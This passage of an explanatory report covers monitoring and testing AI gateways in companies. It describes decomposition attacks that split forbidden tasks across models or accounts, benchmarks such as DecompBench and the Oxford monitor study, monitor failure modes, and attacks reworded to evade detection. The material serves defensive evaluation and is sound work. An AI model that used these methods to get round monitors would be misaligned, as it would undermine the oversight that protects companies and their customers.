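A single person with two accounts can be harder to find. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that in June 2025 the company had banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the violence at Tumbler Ridge (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this person's second account only after the name became public. It promised to strengthen the system.

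These cases also show why more linking raises privacy objections. Anthropic's request data was detailed enough to identify individual researchers at one of the companies, and the same methods could identify an ordinary customer with good reasons to keep two accounts separate. O'Leary's letter describes a need to balance safety with the privacy of the great majority of users, who do nothing wrong.

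### What providers share with one another

If someone splits a task between two providers, the companies have to exchange information to connect the pieces.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share some safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They can share information about attackers and their methods, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Recipients may use it only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, and the Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies. That document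 does not describe members sharing users' requests in a way that would let one member find the rest of a task that began with another.

Distillation has led AI companies to cooperate more closely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the Forum's director later testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing detection, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter the copying.

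The same article lists data that companies could usefully share to counter distillation: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Sharing hashes would help with distillation, where similar prompts arrive thousands of times, but would do little against a split task, because its pieces are different texts with different hashes. Account and network indicators would be more useful, but they are also the most privacy-sensitive.

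The competition objection is that the largest companies could use a safety arrangement to coordinate against rivals or customers. If they shared a list of banned accounts, for example, one company's mistake could shut an innocent customer out of every major service. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

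Supporters of an exemption reply that companies' lawyers hold back cooperation that is probably legal, and that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't protect anyone from private lawsuits or state law. The *Just Security* article, whose authors helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, makes this case. The two sides disagree less about sharing technical indicators than about letting companies agree to delay new models, which was the question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) addressed.

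The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would permit both. Companies relying on it would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risks it lists. Recipients of shared information would need controls against using it for other purposes, and the information-sharing exemption wouldn't cover price-fixing or boycotts. The bill would exempt companies only from antitrust law, so privacy law would still apply, but the bill itself has no rule about removing personal data before sharing. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill.

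Even if the bill passes, it will help only with severe threats, including theft of models by hostile states, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't cover forbidden customer profiles, so the retailer couldn't expect two providers to compare their records of the salesperson's requests.

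## Testing whether the controls work

A gateway may not behave as configured, so someone has to send it requests that it should log, refuse or flag, and check whether it does. Coverage is the first thing to test, because even a good monitor is little use if a third of the calls never reach it.

### Marked calls

The tester writes a harmless request asking the model to repeat a unique code. They send it, with a new code each time, from every combination of network, device and tool that staff use. The networks might be the office, the VPN, guest Wi-Fi and a home connection. The devices might include a managed laptop, a Linux virtual machine on that laptop, a build server and a phone. The tools should include a browser, a coding tool, a short script with a personal key, and the AI button in another product. If the code comes back, a model received the request.

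| Did a model answer? | Is the call in the gateway's log? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The gateway covers this route |
| Yes | No | The call went around the gateway, or the gateway lost the record |
| No | Yes | The gateway refused it, or the provider failed; the log should give the reason |
| No | No | Another control stopped it, or the test itself was broken |

The provider's usage report can help with the second row by showing which key the call used. If it was the gateway's own key, the gateway probably lost the record. If it was another key, the tester has found a bypass.

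Searching for the code works only if the gateway stores text. PayPal's usage record doesn't, so a tester there would use a dedicated login and match calls by time and token count. The tester should also cut some calls off halfway through the answer, which is an easy way to check Sasidharan and colleagues' claim that PayPal's gateway still writes a usage record when this happens.

The results go out of date quickly. A new version of a coding tool can change how it connects, so the tester should repeat the calls on a schedule and after any change to the network.

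### Breaking each check on purpose

The next tests need a trial copy of the gateway with the same rules and fake providers that the tester can set to respond slowly, fail or refuse requests. Running them on the live gateway could block AI use across the whole company, since several of the checks should fail closed.

To test the approved-model list, the tester requests an approved model, a model that doesn't exist, a model barred to the tester's login, and an approved model with an unapproved fallback named in the request body. If the gateway follows PayPal's design, the caller gets the same 404 message for the nonexistent and barred models, but the log records different reasons. If the barred model returns a response, the rule may still be in shadow mode.

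*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* includes a set of cases that works well as a fallback test. In these cases, a request must start at model A and may go to model B only after a retryable failure, such as a timeout.

| What happened | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| A answered | Accept |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accept |
| B answered, and the gateway never tried A | Reject |
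| A failed for a reason that doesn't permit fallback, then B answered | Reject |
| A timed out, then B answered from an unapproved address | Reject |

All five cases involve only approved model names, so a test that checks only names would pass every one. The tester should add a sixth case, in which A refuses on content grounds and returns a success status code. The gateway should then pass the refusal to the caller.

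The list of failures that PayPal's engineers published can serve as a checklist for the remaining tests. The tester writes down the expected result, disables one component and sends an ordinary request. A damaged rules file needs two tests because the correct result depends on whether the gateway is already running or starting up. Making each check very slow, as well as stopping it, is also useful because software often handles a timeout differently from a lost connection.

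### Split-task exercises

In an authorised exercise, employees try to complete a forbidden task by splitting it. The furniture retailer could ask two of its staff to build a profile of an invented customer from test data. Success would harm nobody, and the retailer could easily check the profile against the invented facts.

The company should give written permission that names the testers, the accounts and the dates. The people who review flags shouldn't know about the exercise, since their response is part of what it tests. One manager should know, so that nobody gets disciplined. Testing against the company's own rules is safer than testing against a provider's, because a provider that sees apparent misuse may restrict the whole company's account.

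Jones and colleagues found that two models together could write flawed code that neither would or could write alone. They argue that tests should cover combinations of models and continue after release, because any new model may create a new risk. Their definition of an attacker can supply the rules for a test. The tester has a fixed set of models and a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the tester chooses a model and a prompt, using everything learned so far, and wins by producing something that meets a condition agreed in advance.

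For a company, the set of models to test is its whole approved list. Ten models make 45 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, so it makes sense to start by pairing the most capable models with the most permissive. Each model should also attempt the task alone, both whole and in parts, or the company won't know whether combining models made a difference.

Testers should work from accounts with months of ordinary use. Some monitors keep only a person's most suspicious messages, so the test is unrealistically easy on a new account that contains nothing but the exercise. Testers should also try splitting the task within one session, across several sessions, across several models, and between two colleagues who share their answers. For each attempt, the company records whether the task succeeded, whether the monitor flagged it and, if so, how many pieces the tester already had.

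### What DecompBench adds

Kothamasu and colleagues designed the 253 tasks in DecompBench, which are set in a simulated company, to be splittable. Earlier tests were made by splitting existing harmful tasks, which often left pieces that were still obviously harmful. For DecompBench, the researchers first catalogued 335 neutral actions that an agent could take in the simulated company, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each a diagram of steps that depend on one another, and filled the steps with actions from the catalogue. A model turned the results into written tasks, and the researchers checked every one.

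Each DecompBench task had to meet four conditions: the whole task is harmful, no single action completes it, each piece is harmless alone, and a weak model without safeguards can't do it. The first condition is stricter than it looks. In an older test, OpenAgentSafety, three agents refused only 11% to 29% of the whole tasks. Two of the same agents refused about 90% of DecompBench's whole tasks, so a drop in refusals after splitting means much more on DecompBench.

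DecompBench measures agents, not monitors, and uses one model for all the steps of a task. A company could adapt it by sending successive steps to different approved models through its gateway, under one login, and running its monitor on the log. Most of the scoring would still work because it mainly checks the simulated databases and files, regardless of which model changed them. Running the split tasks takes about 36 hours for one model because the simulated company has to be reset between them. A good result would be only weak evidence that the monitor enforces the company's own rules, since DecompBench wasn't designed around them.

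### Scoring a monitor

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published the Oxford benchmark, the most detailed test of monitors so far. They used its roughly 6,200 transcripts of agents at work to compare 17 monitor configurations. The harmful split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks introduced in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. The other transcripts include harmless counterparts, split tasks with innocent requests mixed in, and runs in which the agent refuses partway through or encounters planted instructions.

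#### AUC

AUC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful transcripts above harmless ones. Suppose a monitor scores three harmful transcripts 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones 5, 2 and 1. The harmful transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The monitor that judged the agent's current action did well on split tasks (0.95) and planted instructions (0.99), but the one that judged what the requests added up to scored only 0.52 on planted instructions. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones. A monitor that reacts to the instruction's text therefore reacts to harmless transcripts too, and the second monitor gave 63% of them the maximum score.

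A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. One configuration had an AUC of 0.91 on split tasks, but it gave the top score to 15% of harmless transcripts, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 15%. Pramod and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 10%. Even 2% is too high for most gateways because violations are so rare, and at that limit five of the six main results with Gemma 4, their principal judge model, had no usable threshold.

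#### The harm window

AUC also doesn't measure when a monitor raises its flag. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a *harm window* in each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one 72-message transcript about stealing staff passwords, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 is too early to justify, and one on message 71 comes after the theft.

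The table shows the share of harmful split tasks that each of four monitors flagged with Gemma 4 as the judge. The first two columns of figures each use the threshold that gave the best result within the 10% limit.

| Monitor | Flagged at any time | First flag in the window | In the window, threshold set on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 33% |
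| Reads everything, judges what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Reads everything, judges the current action | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores them | 93% | 50% | 38% |

Even the best monitor placed its first flag in the window only half the time, and nearly all the misplaced flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which their labelling rules deliberately leave outside the window. In two cases the label was probably too late, and one flag had no good justification. The monitor in the second row also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores for the agent's messages raises its result from 17% to 41%.

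So the monitors' timing was less bad than it looks from the figures, at least for a company that sends flags to a reviewer, because someone preparing a fraud is worth investigating. But a gateway that blocked automatically would often interrupt people who hadn't yet done anything wrong.

#### How far to trust it

Gemma 4 simulated both the agents and their tools. It sometimes had access to the attacker's goal, and may have left clues that real tools wouldn't. For the split tasks, a language model also labelled the message where each harm window opens. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them.

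The transcripts are also fixed. When the researchers had a model reword them to escape detection, it succeeded in at most five of 40 cases, but the model couldn't change what the agent had done. Pramod and colleagues cite another test, SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the attacks were designed to evade monitors and half of them were never caught. The Oxford benchmark is good evidence about which monitor designs are better than others, but it can't be used to predict how many determined insiders a company will catch.

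One accident in the study would make a good test. A judge model with its reasoning mode switched on used up its output allowance before giving a score. The software recorded the missing scores as 1, the most harmless value, and the AUC dropped from 0.967 to 0.5. In effect, the monitor failed open without an error message. The number of different scores also fell from 303 to 10, which anyone can check without knowing which transcripts are harmful.

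### Rules for an honest result

The last column of the table above shows why thresholds should be chosen on separate data. When Pramod and colleagues set the action-judging monitor's threshold using 58 held-out harmless transcripts, the monitor's share of well-timed flags halved, and its false-positive rate on the other harmless transcripts was 13% instead of 10%.

Each family of tasks should also stay within one group. If the customer-profile exercise appears in five wordings, all five belong together, or the monitor will be tested on something it has practically seen before. Sun and colleagues, who studied attackers with unlinkable accounts, divided 82 families into 30 for building the monitors, 20 for the attacker to practise on, 12 for setting thresholds and 20 for the final test. When they then tried 11 new families, the share of the hardest legitimate requests that one monitor wrongly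 blocked rose from 0.6% to 65%.

The test needs to include those hard legitimate requests, which ask for the same thing as an attack step. Without them, a monitor can score well by blocking everyone who groups postcodes. A company can get them from its own delivery planners and accountants. It should also check for accidental differences between the legitimate requests and the attacks. Sun and colleagues found that all their legitimate requests of this kind opened with the same 162 characters, which the original attack requests lacked. A simple word-pattern classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. When they deleted the opening, the AUC fell to 0.49.

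Testers should be allowed to reword a blocked request and try again, as a real attacker would, because monitors that stop a first attempt often miss the second. Nobody should adjust the monitor after seeing the final result. When three of their monitors exceeded the limit on wrongly blocked requests, Sun and colleagues reported it and did not change the thresholds. A company that changes a threshold needs new tasks for the next test.

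Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a monitor catches all 60 tasks in an exercise. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

That is just under 5%, so at 95% confidence the company can rule out miss rates above about 5%, but the monitor could still be missing one task in 20. This assumes that the 60 tasks are independent and resemble the ones real insiders would attempt. If they were ten tasks in six wordings each, the upper limit on the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

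### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor should choose the samples, since a company will naturally present its best ones. They should ask for:

- the results of the marked calls, including the routes that failed and the date of each retest
- the rules in force on a day the auditor picks, who approved them, and whether they were blocking or only logging
- the expected and actual result of each failure test
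- the monitor's test results as counts, with the missed tasks, the threshold and the date somebody set it
- the latest reconciliation of providers' bills with the gateway's records
- a random selection of refusals and closed flags, with the reason for each

A good exercise is to reproduce an old refusal. PayPal's rules always give the same decision for the same facts, so an auditor can replay a decision if the company has kept that version of the rules and the facts it used, such as the person's department and spending at the time. If the company hasn't kept them, nobody can show that the refusal was correct.

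Logs from a rented gateway need more care, because the operator makes the routing decisions and also records them. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* proposes signed records that would let a customer check the route and the charge. The operator could still withhold a record, so the customer has to keep its own list of requests and treat a missing record as a failure.

### Reconstructing a suspected split task

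Suppose the monitor flags the retailer's salesperson for obtaining three of the four parts of a customer profile. An investigator could proceed as follows.

1. **Save the evidence.** Suspend scheduled deletion for the relevant records and get a second person's approval to read the text.
2. **Find every identity.** List the salesperson's login, any applications that called models for them, and any agents they started. An agent may have passed pieces of the work to other agents. Pramod and colleagues point out that the log of the agent that gave out the work contains all the pieces, so it's the best place to start.
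3. **Build one timeline.** Put the calls to all providers in order, with the model that answered and the reason it stopped. Remove repeats where a tool resent the whole conversation.
4. **Connect the calls.** Look for an answer, a file name or an unusual value that turns up in a later request, perhaps to a different model.
5. **List what each answer supplied.** Keep refusals separate.
6. **Look outside the gateway.** Database access logs, shared folders and the web proxy may show where the pieces came from and where they went.
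7. **Try the innocent explanation.** Check the person's duties, see whether colleagues in the same job make similar requests, and then ask them.

Software can help with the fourth step. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) recreated 24 reported cyberattack campaigns as requests in separate sessions, then linked each user's sessions and tool calls in a graph. Seven detectors that used these links reached an F1 between 0.88 and 0.96, while a judge that read single prompts did little better than chance. The comparison favoured the graph-based detectors because the researchers had reworded the attack requests until they passed that kind of judge. A language model wrote the harmless sessions, and the first batch was so different from the attacks that telling them apart was almost trivial. Real office work would probably be harder to separate from attacks, so the links are better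 used as leads to investigate than as findings.

If the gateway kept no text, the provider may still have it, unless the gateway's requests had storage turned off. Even a complete log can prove only that the salesperson received the pieces. The investigator needs the spreadsheet or an admission to prove that the salesperson combined them.
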